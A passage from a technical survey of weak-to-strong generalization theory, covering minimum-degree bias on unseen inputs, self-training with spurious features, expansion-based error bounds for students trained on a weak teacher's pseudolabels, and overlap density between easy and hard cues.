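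The same idea applies to the four-node example if the groups sit at the corners of a square, with domain on one axis and class on the other. A linear network can represent the domain and class patterns but not the mixed one, which has equal values at opposite corners. Even on graph B, it would learn the class pattern and label every photograph correctly. But if the true labels followed the mixed pattern, the network could not learn them. An architecture therefore helps only if it can represent the right patterns but not the wrong ones that a network would otherwise learn.

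HaoChen and Ma devised a test for this and reported that ResNet-18 can separate only a small number of clusters in CIFAR-10. This supports their explanation, but only for one network on one dataset. Their theorems also require the number of features to equal the number of relevant patterns, because extra features could crowd out the right ones.

*The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) later reached a similar conclusion on a related question. It studies when contrastive learning recovers the hidden variables that generated the data, up to a rotation or reflection. If the data violate a diversity condition, minimizing the loss does not guarantee this recovery. In the paper's experiments, more data did not solve the problem, and recovery required constraints on the network's structure. A very low pretraining loss, even on plentiful data, therefore does not show that a student groups the inputs in T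 by their true labels.

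## What students do on inputs they never saw labeled, 2020 to 2023

An architecture can keep a network from grouping inputs wrongly, but it can also bias the network toward a particular wrong answer. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, using tasks whose true function they knew. They withheld part of the input space, trained networks to fit the rest almost perfectly, and then worked out which function each network had learned. The training part corresponds to S, with every label correct, and the withheld part to T.

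### A product with one factor fixed

Suppose every input is a list of 1s and −1s, the true label is the product x₁x₂, and training includes only inputs with x₂ = 1.

| x₁ | x₂ | True label | Student that learns x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (S) | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 (S) | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 (T) | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 (T) | 1 | −1 |

On S, the functions x₁ and x₁x₂ are identical. A student that learns x₁ fits every training point and is wrong on every point in T. As with color and shape, the labels on S do not determine the answers on T, but Abbe and colleagues can often predict which answers a network will give.

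Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of products of inputs. The *degree* of a product is the number of inputs in it, so x₁ has degree 1 and x₁x₂ has degree 2. The *minimum-degree interpolator* is the function that fits S with as little weight as possible on the highest-degree products, then on the next highest, and so on. In the example, this function is x₁.

Networks may also learn a mixture, (1 − a)x₁ + a·x₁x₂, which fits S for any value of a. Abbe and colleagues call a the leakage. On T, the mixture equals (1 − 2a)x₁, while the true label is −x₁, so its sign is wrong on all of T unless a is at least one half. A student with 10% leakage, for example, gets every unseen input wrong even though it has learned a little of the true function.

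### Why low degree wins

The main theorem concerns random-feature models, which are two-layer networks with a random, fixed first layer. In a typical random feature of d inputs, the squared coefficient of a given product of k inputs is on the order of 1/dᵏ. Building that product from the features therefore takes trained weights with a squared size on the order of dᵏ. Gradient descent that starts from zero finds the fit with the smallest weights, so it is biased toward low-degree fits.

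In the example, if the omitted constants all equal 1, the squared size of the weights is

(1 − a)²d + a²d²,

which is lowest at a = 1/(d + 1). The leakage is about 6% with 15 inputs and 1% with 100.

The theorem requires the true function and the withheld region to depend on a fixed number of inputs as d grows. It also needs an unlimited number of random features and an activation function that produces enough of each product. The common ReLU activation does not fully meet this last condition, and under it a product of three inputs has no clear advantage over a product of four.

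Abbe and colleagues also prove a version for two kinds of linear network that start from small weights, when the true function is linear and one input is fixed in training. If the label is x₁ + x₂ and x₂ is always 1, such a network learns approximately x₁ + 1. These proofs do not cover x₁x₂, which a linear network cannot represent.

The evidence for transformers is experimental. On three tasks with 15 inputs, a transformer in which every position can attend to every other came very close to the minimum-degree interpolator, as did a random-feature model. An ordinary network with four hidden layers and a two-layer network with a different scaling of its weights both kept part of the higher-degree terms. Large learning rates could make these two networks keep more of them.

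The preference for low degree may also explain some failures on longer problems. Suppose the label is x₁x₂x₃ and training includes only inputs with at most one −1. The function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2 fits all of them, but it gives −3 on inputs with two −1s, whose true label is 1. If the label is a product of 15 variables and the training inputs have at most six −1s, the theorem implies that the squared error of the minimum-degree interpolator exceeds nine million, even though every label is 1 or −1.

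### Exceptions and later results

The preference can weaken when a task has few irrelevant inputs. When the target was a product of four inputs, with one fixed and no other inputs present, the transformer almost recovered the true function. Adding a few irrelevant inputs made it ignore the fixed one.

The kind of attention matters too. In a 2024 extension of the paper, Abbe and colleagues tried transformers in which each position can attend only to itself and earlier ones, with no other information about position. They trained these models on the product of two inputs, one of them held fixed, and tested eight arrangements of the two inputs among 16 positions. All of these students fit S. Their average leakage was at most 0.15 in six arrangements, but 0.47 and 0.55 in the other two. By the formula above, the average function is still wrong on all of T at 0.47 and right on all of it at 0.55,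 though its outputs on T are close to zero in both cases.

Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, found that the rule can fail when inputs take more than two values. They trained a transformer on x₁x₂ with inputs from −1, 0 and 1, using only cases in which at least one of the two factors was 1. The lowest-degree fit is x₁ + x₂ − 1. The transformer instead learned something very close to

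½(x₁ + x₂ − x₁² + x₁x₂ − x₂² + x₁²x₂²),

which has degree 4. On these inputs, the formula always equals the smaller of x₁ and x₂, so the student had still found a simple rule, though not a low-degree one. It is wrong on three of the four unseen combinations. For random-feature models, the result depended on the activation function and the scale of the random weights.

Two other works extend the theory. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves that a minimum-degree interpolator never uses inputs that stay fixed throughout training, so it fails to learn any target that depends on them. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) replaces degree with sensitivity, the number of inputs that would alter the output if changed individually. It proves that randomly initialized transformers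 are biased toward low sensitivity and reports that the bias persists after training. The theory also predicts that transformers effectively cannot learn a function called FIRST, but in the experiments they learned it at practical input lengths.

Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Transformers Logical*, confirmed the basic failure and found a way around it. They withheld only the inputs with x₁ = x₂ = −1, where the lowest-degree fit, x₁ + x₂ − 1, gives −3 instead of 1. In five runs, a standard transformer had 100% accuracy on S and 0% on T. They then added an attention mask, initially set to connect the two relevant inputs. The mask is a table of adjustable numbers that strengthen or weaken the links between positions. With it, accuracy on T rose to 100% in all five runs. Blank and random masks left accuracy on T at 0%. Starting weights that produced the right attention pattern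 also left it at 0%, because the pattern was lost during training. The method requires the designer to know already which inputs interact. Ma and colleagues call this an oracle assumption.

### Self-training with a misleading feature

None of these students trained on inputs from T. Unlabeled inputs from T can help if they show that a feature no longer correlates with the others. In *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020) study a *spurious* feature, which predicts the label in the labeled data but is unrelated to it in the unlabeled data. For example, nearly all labeled images of the digit 3 might be red, while unlabeled 3s come in every color. The student first trains on the labeled images. It then labels the unlabeled images itself, takes one training step on those labels, and relabels the images.

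In the theory, the student's score for an input is the sum of a signal part m and a spurious part. The sign of the score determines the class, and the loss is e^(−|score|), which is low for any confident answer. Since the spurious part is unrelated to m in the unlabeled data, it acts as random noise. For example, the noise could be 1 half the time and −1 the other half.

| Signal part m | Loss without noise | Average loss with noise | Effect of training on the spurious weight |
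|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.21 | shrinks it |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.37 | increases it |

If the signal already gives a fairly confident answer, noise raises the average loss, so training removes the noise. If the signal gives no answer, any noise makes the prediction more confident, so training strengthens the spurious feature.

Whether self-training removes the feature depends on the balance between these two kinds of input. Chen and colleagues prove that the weight on the spurious feature shrinks toward zero under three conditions. The initial student must be fairly accurate on the unlabeled data, it must not rely too much on the spurious feature, and the signal must separate the classes well without the classes forming isolated, very narrow clusters.

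The last condition excludes a case in which a low loss is misleading. Suppose m is 10 or −10 for 95% of inputs and 0 for the other 5%. Noise raises the loss by about 0.000025 on each input where m is 10 or −10, but lowers it by 0.63 on each input where m is 0. Training then increases the spurious weight, even though the student started with a low loss and answered almost every input correctly.

The experiments used neural networks.

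| Accuracy on the unlabeled population (%) | Before self-training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ten digits, color matches label in 95% of labeled images | 82 | 91 |
| Ten digits, color matches label in 97% of labeled images | 72 | 67 |
| Two groups of digits | 94 | 96 |
| Gender in celebrity photographs, hair color spurious | 81 | 88 |

Raising the match between color and label by two points turned a nine-point gain into a five-point loss, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the weaker initial student. On the two-group task, they also checked whether self-training made each prediction stronger in the same direction and less dependent on color, as the theory describes. It did for 93% of all test images, but for only 271 of the 349 images whose wrong labels it corrected.

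Chen and colleagues recommend self-training on large, diverse unlabeled datasets, but this may not work as well when the teacher's labels stay fixed. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) trained teachers on images in which at most 5% broke the spurious pattern. On four benchmarks, students improved on these teachers when the unlabeled images had the same share of pattern-breaking images, but the average improvement shrank as that share rose to 50%. One likely reason is that the student then trains on more images that the teacher mislabels, and those labels are never corrected.

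### Labels that spread to the wrong class

Both results can be described in terms of expansion. A student that learns x₁ treats two inputs as neighbors if they differ only in x₂. Every input in T then has a neighbor in S, so labels spread to all of T. But the two neighbors always have opposite true labels, so separation fails completely. Consistency training would not help if its altered copies flipped x₂, because it would penalize the true function and reward predicting from x₁.

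In Chen and colleagues' digits, a green 3 resembles both other 3s and other green digits. Self-training makes the student's predictions more consistent across inputs that share the feature it already relies on most. The student stops using color if its initial predictions depend mostly on shape, but if they depend mostly on color, self-training can strengthen that reliance.

More generally, if the pseudolabels are correct and a student fits S perfectly and is fully consistent, it must be wrong on every input in T that has a neighbor of another class in S. Suppose a teacher correctly labels 200 newspaper reviews that praise a film and 200 that criticize one. It abstains on 600 reviews from a satirical website, half worded as praise and half as criticism, because 60% of each half mean the opposite. The student treats all reviews worded as praise as neighbors of each other, and does the same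 with those worded as criticism. It assigns 99.9% probability to the label that each review's wording suggests.

The student's average training loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the correct label, is 0.001. On T, the student is wrong about 360 of 600 reviews, and its average loss is 4.1. Giving each label a probability of 50% every time would result in an average loss of 0.69. The table compares this case with one in which every satirical review is sincere.

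| | 60% mean the opposite | All are sincere |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out reviews from S | 100% | 100% |
| Reviews in S with a neighbor in S of the other class | 0% | 0% |
| Reviews in S and T that get the same label as their neighbors | 100% | 100% |
| Student's confidence on T | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Reviews in T that the student calls positive | 50% | 50% |
| Reviews in T that are truly positive | 50% | 50% |
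| All reviews with a neighbor of the other class (μ) | 100% | 0% |
| Error on T | 60% | 0% |

The first five rows are identical in the two cases, and a trainer can measure them without labels from T. The trainer can also check that every review in T has neighbors in S, so labels can spread from S to T. Knowing the true share of positive reviews in T would not help, because the errors in the two directions cancel. The trainer would need true labels from T to measure the separation error μ or the error on T, because separation looks perfect within S but fails between S and T.

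A trainer who trains several students can also measure how often they disagree on T. Disagreement would show that S does not determine the answer, but students can also agree on a wrong answer, as all five of Ma and colleagues' standard transformers did on the withheld inputs.

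## Error bounds for inputs the teacher skips, 2024

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024, first released in 2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues gave the theory of weak teachers a new test case by fine-tuning models from the GPT-4 family on labels from much smaller models. They measured how much of the gap the student closed between the teacher's accuracy and the accuracy the same student reaches with true labels. With a teacher at the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically closed about half of this gap on 22 language tasks, and it closed nearly 80% when an extra training term reinforced its confidence in its own predictions. Students usually closed only about 10% when the task was to predict which ChatGPT answers people prefer.

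Since these teachers labeled every input, the whole gain came from pseudolabel correction. The 2024 theory of Lang and colleagues covers both effects and does not require the teacher to label a minimum share of inputs. By contrast, an error bound that Wei and colleagues published in 2020 has to count every abstention as an error, and it applies only if the teacher labels at least two thirds of the inputs.

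### Two theorems about neighbors

Both theorems apply to each true class separately, so this paragraph considers only the negative reviews. The teacher labels some of them correctly, mislabels others and skips the rest. Let α be the share of covered (labeled) negative reviews that the teacher mislabels, which must be below one half. Neighbors can be defined by any symmetric relation between two reviews, such as one being a paraphrase of the other. The student is consistent on a review if it gives that review and all of the review's neighbors the same label.

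Expansion here compares a group's share of T with its neighbors' share of another set, such as the correctly labeled part of S. If the factor c is 0.75, a group that makes up 20% of T must have neighbors that make up more than 15% of that other set. The factor is normally at most 1, because even the neighbors of all of T cannot make up more than 100% of the other set.

| | Correction on S | Coverage expansion on T |
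|---|---|---|
| Groups that must expand | Correctly labeled inputs that the student gets right | Inputs in T that the student gets wrong, and inputs in T that it gets right |
| Where their neighbors must be | Among the teacher's errors | Among correctly labeled inputs for the wrong answers, and among the teacher's errors for the right ones |

Only neighbors of the same true class count toward the expansion c, so the theorems don't need an additional assumption about class separation. If a group's only neighbors belong to the other class, its expansion is zero.

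If the student is right and consistent on 96% of the correctly labeled inputs, and c is 75%, then at least 72% of the teacher's errors are neighbors of those inputs. The student gives these neighbors the same label, which is the true one, so it corrects at least 72% of the errors. To copy more than the remaining 28%, it would have to be inconsistent or wrong on more of the correctly labeled inputs.

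To turn this into a bound, let d be the share of S on which the student disagrees with the teacher, and r the share of inputs on which it is inconsistent. If d and r are not too large, then

error on S ≤ d + α(1 − 3c/2) + r × 2α/(1 − 2α).

Without expansion, the only bound on the error is d + α. Suppose α is 10%, c is 75%, d is 12% and r is 2%. The bound without expansion is 22%, and the formula lowers it to 11.3%, which is still above the teacher's 10%. A tighter but harder-to-read version in the paper's appendix gives 8.2%, which is below 10% and so guarantees correction.

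### Why the teacher's errors help on T

The theorem for T has one more quantity, q, which exempts small groups from the expansion requirement. If

d + r < c(1 − q − α),

then

error on T ≤ r × (1 + α/(1 − 2α)) + max[q, (d − cα)/(c(1 − 2α))].

With the same numbers and q at 5%, the condition holds because 14% is less than 63.8%. The first term of the bound is 0.02 × 1.125 = 2.25%. The second is the larger of 5% and (0.12 − 0.075)/0.6 = 7.5%, so it is 7.5%. The two terms add up to 9.75%, so the student is wrong on at most 9.75% of T, where it had no labels.

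The proof counts how often the student's wrong answers on T force it to disagree with the teacher on S. Suppose for simplicity that the student is fully consistent and gets a share u of T wrong. The inputs it gets wrong have neighbors in S that make up at least a share cu of the correctly labeled inputs there. Because the student is consistent, it gives those neighbors the same wrong label, so it disagrees with the teacher on at least a share (1 − α)cu of S.

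Its right answers on T have neighbors too, at least c(1 − u) of the teacher's errors. The student gives those neighbors the true label and so disagrees with the teacher again, on another αc(1 − u) of S. Adding the two gives

d ≥ (1 − α)cu + αc(1 − u) = cα + c(1 − 2α)u,

and solving for u gives the second term of the bound. When c is 1 and q and r are zero, this is the co-training formula.

In the example, even a student with no errors on T disagrees with the teacher on at least 7.5% of S, so wrong answers on T can account for only 4.5 of the 12 points of disagreement. Each percentage point of error on T adds at least 0.6 points of disagreement, so the student's error on T is at most 7.5%, before the allowance for inconsistent inputs.

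Lang and colleagues also prove a weaker theorem, which assumes only that wrong answers have correctly labeled neighbors. All 12 points of disagreement could then come from errors on T, and the bound doubles to 19.8%. Neighbors among the teacher's errors tighten the bound because they make part of the disagreement unavoidable for a good student.

The next table keeps the other numbers fixed and varies c, using the sharper version of the bound for S.

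| c | Error on S at most | Error on T at most | Error on T at most, by the weaker theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.0% | 7.3% | 15.3% |
| 75% | 8.2% | 9.8% | 19.8% |
| 50% | 13.1% | 19.8% | 28.7% |
| 25% | 17.7% | 49.8% | 55.3% |

At a factor of 25%, the theorem guarantees almost nothing on T. The guarantee on S weakens more slowly because the student's fit to the teacher limits the student's error there, even without expansion.

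The second half of the argument fails for a student that gets nearly all of T wrong, because such a student has too few right answers there. The condition on d and r excludes this case. With these numbers, the student's wrong answers would force disagreement on about 63% of S, but the actual figure is 12%.

### Which groups have to expand

Some small groups in T may have no neighbors in S. If 3% of the uncovered negative reviews are in verse and no covered review resembles them, the student can get all of them wrong without fitting S any worse. Setting q to 5% excludes error sets of up to that size from the theorem, but the bound can then never fall below q. If the disagreement in the example dropped to 10%, the formula inside the maximum would give 4.2%, so the bound would be 5%.

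The theorem needs expansion only for groups larger than q that some student in the class could produce, as the set of its consistent mistakes or its consistent right answers. Requiring every group larger than q to expand would still be too strict, because a group made up of the reviews in T that have no neighbors in S would fail by construction. A linear classifier on sentence embeddings could not produce every such group, since it has a single flat boundary and cannot be wrong on an arbitrary scatter of reviews and right on everything around them. Because the assumption depends on the student's similarity structure as well as on the data, the same reviews and paraphrases may satisfy it for one kind of student and violate it for another.

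This restriction also makes it possible to estimate c from a sample. Computer scientists know no efficient way to check whether every subset expands. But with two labels, the VC dimension of the family of possible mistake sets is no larger than that of the class of students. (The VC dimension of a class is roughly the largest number of inputs it can label in every possible way.) Lang and colleagues prove that a sample of n inputs overestimates c by at most on the order of √(VC dimension/n), for all of these sets at once.

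### Consistency on average

Full consistency is the least realistic assumption in the theorems so far. For almost any input, a real network will often label some paraphrase or slightly altered image differently. Earlier expansion theories excluded such cases for most inputs. Lang and colleagues allow them for every input, as long as the student gives most inputs the same label as most of their neighbors.

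Suppose a randomly chosen neighbor gets a different label 0.2% of the time. Then at most 2% of inputs can have more than 10% of their neighbors labeled differently, since otherwise the average would exceed 0.2%. This 2% replaces r in the bounds.

With this relaxation, ordinary expansion is no longer enough. A group in T might have 95% of its link weight on a few very common reviews that make up 1% of the correctly labeled inputs, and the other 5% on many rare reviews that make up another 40%. The group's neighbors then cover 41% of the correctly labeled inputs, but a student could break every link to the rare reviews and still be consistent on 95% of the link weight. *Robust expansion* counts only the smallest set of neighbors that holds at least 90% of the link weight, which here is at most 1% of the correctly labeled inputs. Both theorems hold if robust expansion replaces ordinary expansion.

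The new condition is hard to meet when the teacher labels few inputs. If fewer than 10% of a group's links lead into S, the smallest set can leave out S entirely, and the group's robust expansion is zero. The bag-of-words student shows why the theorem has to be this strict. It labels every review in T negative, along with every paraphrase that contains neither of the rule's words. Its answer changes only when a paraphrase adds "incredible". If such paraphrases are rare, this student is consistent on average and fits the pseudolabels perfectly, yet it gets every positive review in T wrong. Choosing neighborhoods that contain only links between S and T avoids zero expansion, but the student must then be consistent across those links, and the bag-of-words student is not.

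### The film-review test

Lang and colleagues checked their assumptions on the IMDb reviews, with the two-word rule as the teacher and the SentenceBERT classifier as the student. They defined neighbors as the paraphrases a pretrained model could generate.

A random sample of reviews would contain almost no pairs of paraphrases, so the researchers generated the neighbors instead. They took a review the teacher had labeled and had the paraphrase model rewrite it without the words "horrible" and "incredible", which puts the new review in T, the set the teacher skips. They then had GPT-4 paraphrase a sentence of the new review to include whichever of the two words the original lacked, which gives a review with the opposite pseudolabel. For example, "an incredible burden" became "a burden" and then "a horrible burden". A classifier trained on true labels rejected paraphrases that seemed to have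 changed class.

The factor c is then a ratio. If a student is wrong on 15% of the negative reviews in T, and 12% of the correctly labeled negative reviews in S have a paraphrase among those mistakes, the ratio is 12/15, or 80%. Lang and colleagues trained five students, each on a different random 80% of the covered training reviews, and used the smallest ratio. They used pseudolabels, not true labels, to decide when to stop training, and did not tune the training settings.

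| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's error on S (α) | 11% | 33% |
| Student's disagreement with the teacher on S, worst run (d) | 12% | 29% |
| Expansion within S, from correct labels to errors | 85% | 50% |
| Bound on the error on S | 5% | 37% |
| Student's error on S, worst run | 4% | 35% |
| Expansion from T to correct labels | 16% | 75% |
| Expansion from T to the teacher's errors | 98% | 55% |
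| Bound on the error on T | 37% | 33% |
| Student's error on T, worst run | 16% | 29% |

On S, the bound is below the teacher's error for negative reviews and above it for positive ones. In the worst run, the student's error was also lower than the teacher's on negative reviews and slightly higher on positive ones.

Both bounds are below 50% on T. A low error in only one class would mean little, since a student can achieve this by giving every review in T the same label, as the bag-of-words student does.

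These bounds use a version of the theorem with separate factors, c₁ for expansion to correct labels and c₂ for expansion to the teacher's errors. The main term becomes

(d − c₂α)/(c₁ − (c₁ + c₂)α).

Nearly all of the guarantee comes from c₂. The weaker theorem ignores the teacher's errors, and with the same measurements it gives error bounds of 84% for negative reviews and 58% for positive ones, both worse than guessing.

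The bound for negative reviews is also fragile. With the rounded figures from the table, the formula divides about 1.2% by 3.5%, so one more percentage point of disagreement on S would add about 29 points to the bound, compared with about three for positive reviews. The figure for c₂ comes from only about 100 reviews in a test set of 25,000, because about 4% of the reviews are both negative and covered, and the teacher mislabels about a tenth of those.

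Lang and colleagues also left the inconsistent share r out of the published bounds, because they were testing for expansion. The proof implies that each percentage point of r would add about four points to the bound for negative reviews and about 1.6 points for positive ones. For negative reviews, the theorem would not apply if r exceeded about 2%, even with q at zero. The test therefore supports the theory better for positive reviews than for negative ones, and neither published bound is a complete guarantee.

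### What it takes to measure expansion

The estimate of c could be too high because the search for the worst-expanding set was heuristic. Lang and colleagues trained only five students, and one of the many other possible students in the class might have a mistake set with fewer neighbors. This matters more for claims about students trained later than for the five themselves, because the proof uses only a student's own mistakes and right answers. The estimate could also be too low, because each covered review contributed only one paraphrase per measurement, which could have missed a neighbor among the mistakes.

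The neighborhood appears only in the analysis, and the students never trained on paraphrases. A bound is valid for every definition of neighbors that meets its conditions, so a researcher may use whichever definition gives the lowest bound. Wider neighborhoods give each group more neighbors but make it harder for the student to be consistent. The test covers one definition, on one dataset, with one two-word rule, and Lang and colleagues call their experiments limited in scope.

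Measuring expansion requires true labels, which is the most important limit for tasks that no one can check. Without them, a trainer can compute how often the student disagrees with the teacher overall and how often it is inconsistent. But the bounds use d and r for each true class separately, and sorting the inputs by true class requires true labels. True labels are also needed on S to separate the teacher's errors from its correct labels, and on T to find the student's mistakes. The paraphrases need checking too, and in the film-review test the classifier that checked them had learned from true labels and had an error of 10.6%.

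Anyone with true labels for a random sample of T could count the student's errors on it. Measuring expansion therefore helps test an explanation of the student's success, but it can't replace the labels. Lang and colleagues likewise say its purpose is to give evidence for their assumptions.

In the earlier example of satirical reviews, the negative ones worded as praise have only positive neighbors in S, so their expansion is zero and the theorem rightly gives no guarantee. But a trainer who took the wording at face value would count those reviews as positive and find that their expansion is very high.

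### Explanations that do not use expansion, 2025 and 2026

Another group of theories treats training on pseudolabels as a projection. Suppose the student's possible prediction functions form a convex set, which means that any average of two of them is also in the set, and suppose the true function is among them. The student that fits the teacher best is then the point in the set closest to the teacher's function. By a version of Pythagoras's theorem, if the error is the mean squared distance to the truth,

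student's error ≤ teacher's error − squared distance between student and teacher.

If the teacher's error is 10 and the student is at a squared distance of 4 from the teacher, the student's error is at most 6. Charikar and colleagues analyzed this case in 2024. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the analysis to other measures of error.

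In this theory, more disagreement means a larger gain, while in the expansion bounds it means a weaker guarantee. The two are compatible because they concern different kinds of disagreement. A best-fitting student disagrees with the teacher only where it can't avoid doing so. The expansion bound subtracts the disagreement that a good student can't avoid and counts only the excess as a possible sign of errors. But the projection argument explains only correction, because the teacher has no predictions on T to project. Li and Cai's 2026 analysis of which teacher errors a student inherits has the same limit, since their teachers label every input.

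Pretraining offers a different explanation of the student's success on inputs beyond the teacher's ability. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) studies a task that depends on an easy direction and a hard direction in the input. The teacher starts from random weights and learns only the easy direction. The student already has the hard direction from pretraining on other tasks and picks up the easy one from the teacher's imperfect labels, so it ends up with some of both. Too much training on those labels can make it forget the hard direction.

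If the inputs in T depended on the hard direction, such a student could answer them from what it already knew. The labels would only need to indicate which task to perform, without spreading from neighbor to neighbor. Burns and colleagues give much the same intuition for their results. This account is compatible with expansion, because pretraining also shapes which inputs a student treats alike. But the question then becomes whether pretraining taught the student the right thing, which cannot be determined from the teacher's labels alone.

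*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) shows how a student can learn from its teacher's labels something the teacher can't represent. Each input has two patches that carry signals about the class and one that carries noise. Some inputs have only easy signals, some have only hard ones, and some have both. A hard signal can appear with either sign, much as a dog's tail might be dark on a light background or light on a dark one. The teacher is a linear network, so if it scores the dark tail as "dog", it must score the light one as "not dog". It is therefore right exactly half the time on inputs with only hard signals. If these make up 10% of all inputs, its error is at least 5%. The student has an extra nonlinear step and can use a separate filter for each sign.

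The student can outperform the teacher because some inputs contain both signals. The teacher can label these inputs correctly from the easy signal, and the student can then associate the hard signal with the same label. Oh and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the student's error on new inputs comes close to zero early in training, while it still disagrees with a substantial share of the pseudolabels. In their experiments, continuing to train until the student fitted every pseudolabel left it about as inaccurate as the teacher. With less data, the student fits all the pseudolabels, including the wrong ones, by memorizing noise, and it may still do well or badly on new inputs, depending on the amount of data.

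This result addresses a gap in the 2024 theory. An expansion bound applies to any student that fits S and is consistent, but it doesn't establish whether ordinary training will produce such a student. Oh and colleagues analyze gradient descent itself, though only for two small networks on artificial data.

Their teacher labels every input, so the inputs with only hard signals are not part of T, the set of inputs the teacher skips, though they resemble it. Discarding the teacher's labels for them would probably do little harm, since half of those labels are wrong, but the theorem does not cover that case. The theorem also requires inputs with both signals to outnumber those with only hard signals by a large enough factor, which is consistent with work by Shin and colleagues on data that mix easy and hard patterns.

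## Inputs with both an easy and a hard cue, 2022 to 2026

Both the teacher and the student can use an *easy cue*, but only the student can use a *hard cue*. For the two-word rule that sorts film reviews, "horrible" is an easy cue and "tedious" is a hard one. In the model of Oh and colleagues, the student learns a hard cue from inputs that also contain an easy one. Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, propose that the supply of such inputs largely determines how far a student can surpass its teacher.

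| Review | Cues | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|
| "A horrible film" | Easy only | Labels it correctly |
| "A horrible, tedious film" | Both | Labels it correctly because of "horrible" |
| "A tedious film" | Hard only | Abstains |

The student sees "tedious" with a correct label in the second review, and can then use the word to label the third. Shin and colleagues call inputs with both cues *overlap* points, and call the share of the data made up of these points the *overlap density*. The teachers in their study label every input, so they have to guess on reviews like the third.

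### Fifty or 300 useful examples out of 1,000

A hypothetical training set has 1,000 inputs from two equally common classes. The hard cue has two forms, one for each class. The teacher is right on 90% of the inputs that contain the easy cue. Another 200 inputs contain only the hard cue, and the teacher is right on half of them.

| | 50 overlap inputs | 300 overlap inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Easy-only inputs | 750 | 500 |
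| Hard-only inputs, labeled right and wrong | 100 and 100 | 100 and 100 |
| Overlap inputs, labeled right and wrong | 45 and 5 | 270 and 30 |
| How often the hard cue matches the pseudolabel | 58% | 74% |
| Best match among 1,000 irrelevant patterns | about 61% | about 58% |

The easy-only inputs don't contain the hard cue, so they provide no evidence about it. On the hard-only inputs, the right and wrong labels cancel out. All the usable evidence comes from the 50 or 300 overlap inputs.

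The last row shows why 50 overlap inputs may be too few. Nothing marks the hard cue in advance among the patterns a student can represent. If the student can also represent 1,000 irrelevant patterns that are equally common, one of them will match the pseudolabels 61% of the time by chance, more often than the real cue does. With 300 overlap inputs, the real cue clearly stands out, but adding another 1,000 easy-only inputs would not help.

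Shin and colleagues give an informal argument for this way of counting, which is exact only if the teacher's labels on hard-only inputs are pure guesses. If the teacher labeled 120 of the 200 hard-only inputs correctly, correct labels would outnumber wrong ones by 40, the same lead that 50 overlap inputs provide, though with more noise.

### What the theorem adds

Shin and colleagues adapt the 2024 expansion bounds in their main theorem. They assume that correctly labeled overlap inputs have enough neighbors among the hard-only inputs the teacher mislabels. Under this assumption, a consistent student corrects those labels.

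For one true class, let β be the teacher's error on hard-only inputs and d the share of them on which the student disagrees with the teacher. Let e be the share of correctly labeled overlap inputs on which the student disagrees with the teacher, plus the share on which it is inconsistent. If the student fits the overlap inputs well enough, then

error on hard-only inputs ≤ d + β − 2cβ(1 − e).

Suppose β and d are both 40% and e is 2%. With an expansion factor c of 0.9, the bound is 9.4%, far below the teacher's error. With c at 0.5, the bound is 40.8%, so the theorem does not guarantee any improvement.

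A second theorem applies the weaker 2024 bound for T to hard-only inputs where the teacher abstains, with the correctly labeled overlap inputs as their neighbors. If the teacher mislabels 10% of the overlap inputs, the student disagrees with it on 11% of them, and c is 0.8, the main term of the bound is 0.11/(0.8 × 0.9), or 15.3%. Any inconsistency on the hard-only inputs increases the bound.

Both bounds use shares within each group, so they don't depend on the overlap density and are the same whether overlap inputs make up 5% or 30% of the data. They also assume that correct behavior carries over from overlap inputs to hard-only ones. The claim that more overlap helps therefore rests on the counting argument and the experiments.

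### Finding overlap inputs without true labels

An easy-only input and an overlap input look the same to the teacher, which labels both with confidence. Shin and colleagues separate them in four steps:

1. Record the teacher's confidence in each of its labels.
2. Classify the inputs with low confidence as hard-only.
3. For every other input, find its highest similarity to any hard-only input, usually in the last layer of a neural network.
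4. Classify the inputs with high similarity as overlap and the rest as easy-only.

An algorithm sets each cutoff by looking for a point in the sorted scores where their distribution changes. Step 3 can work because overlap inputs are more similar to hard-only inputs than easy-only inputs are. For example, if each input is represented by two numbers, one for the easy cue and one for the hard cue, a hard-only input is (0, 1), an easy-only input is (1, 0) and an overlap input is (1, 1). The cosine similarity to the hard-only input is 0 for the easy-only input and 0.71 for the overlap input. Shin and colleagues prove that a similar score separates overlap inputs from easy-only ones on average when each group is a bell-shaped cluster. Mistakes become more likely with more noise or more dimensions.

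The procedure can fail in step 2 because a teacher may have low confidence in its answer for a blurry image that contains no cue, or high confidence in a wrong answer.

### Experiments with more and less overlap

Shin and colleagues ran the procedure on 19 language datasets, with a 0.5-billion-parameter model as the teacher and an 8-billion-parameter model as the student. The estimated overlap varied widely. Each dataset in the table has 5,000 inputs, and the counts are averages over 20 runs.

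| Dataset | Easy only | Hard only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon product reviews | 744 | 407 | 3,850 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 499 | 2,957 | 1,545 |
| PAWS (recognizing paraphrases) | 1,808 | 2,529 | 663 |

For each dataset, Shin and colleagues then built training sets of a fixed size and varied the overlap share from 0% to 100%. The student's accuracy generally rose with that share. They describe three regimes. With too little overlap, or with very noisy detection, the student was less accurate than its teacher. With moderate overlap, it was about as accurate as the teacher or slightly more so. With a lot of overlap, its accuracy came close to that of the same model trained on true labels. They report the same general pattern on nine datasets from the WRENCH collection, where the teacher was a statistical model that combined hand-written rules.

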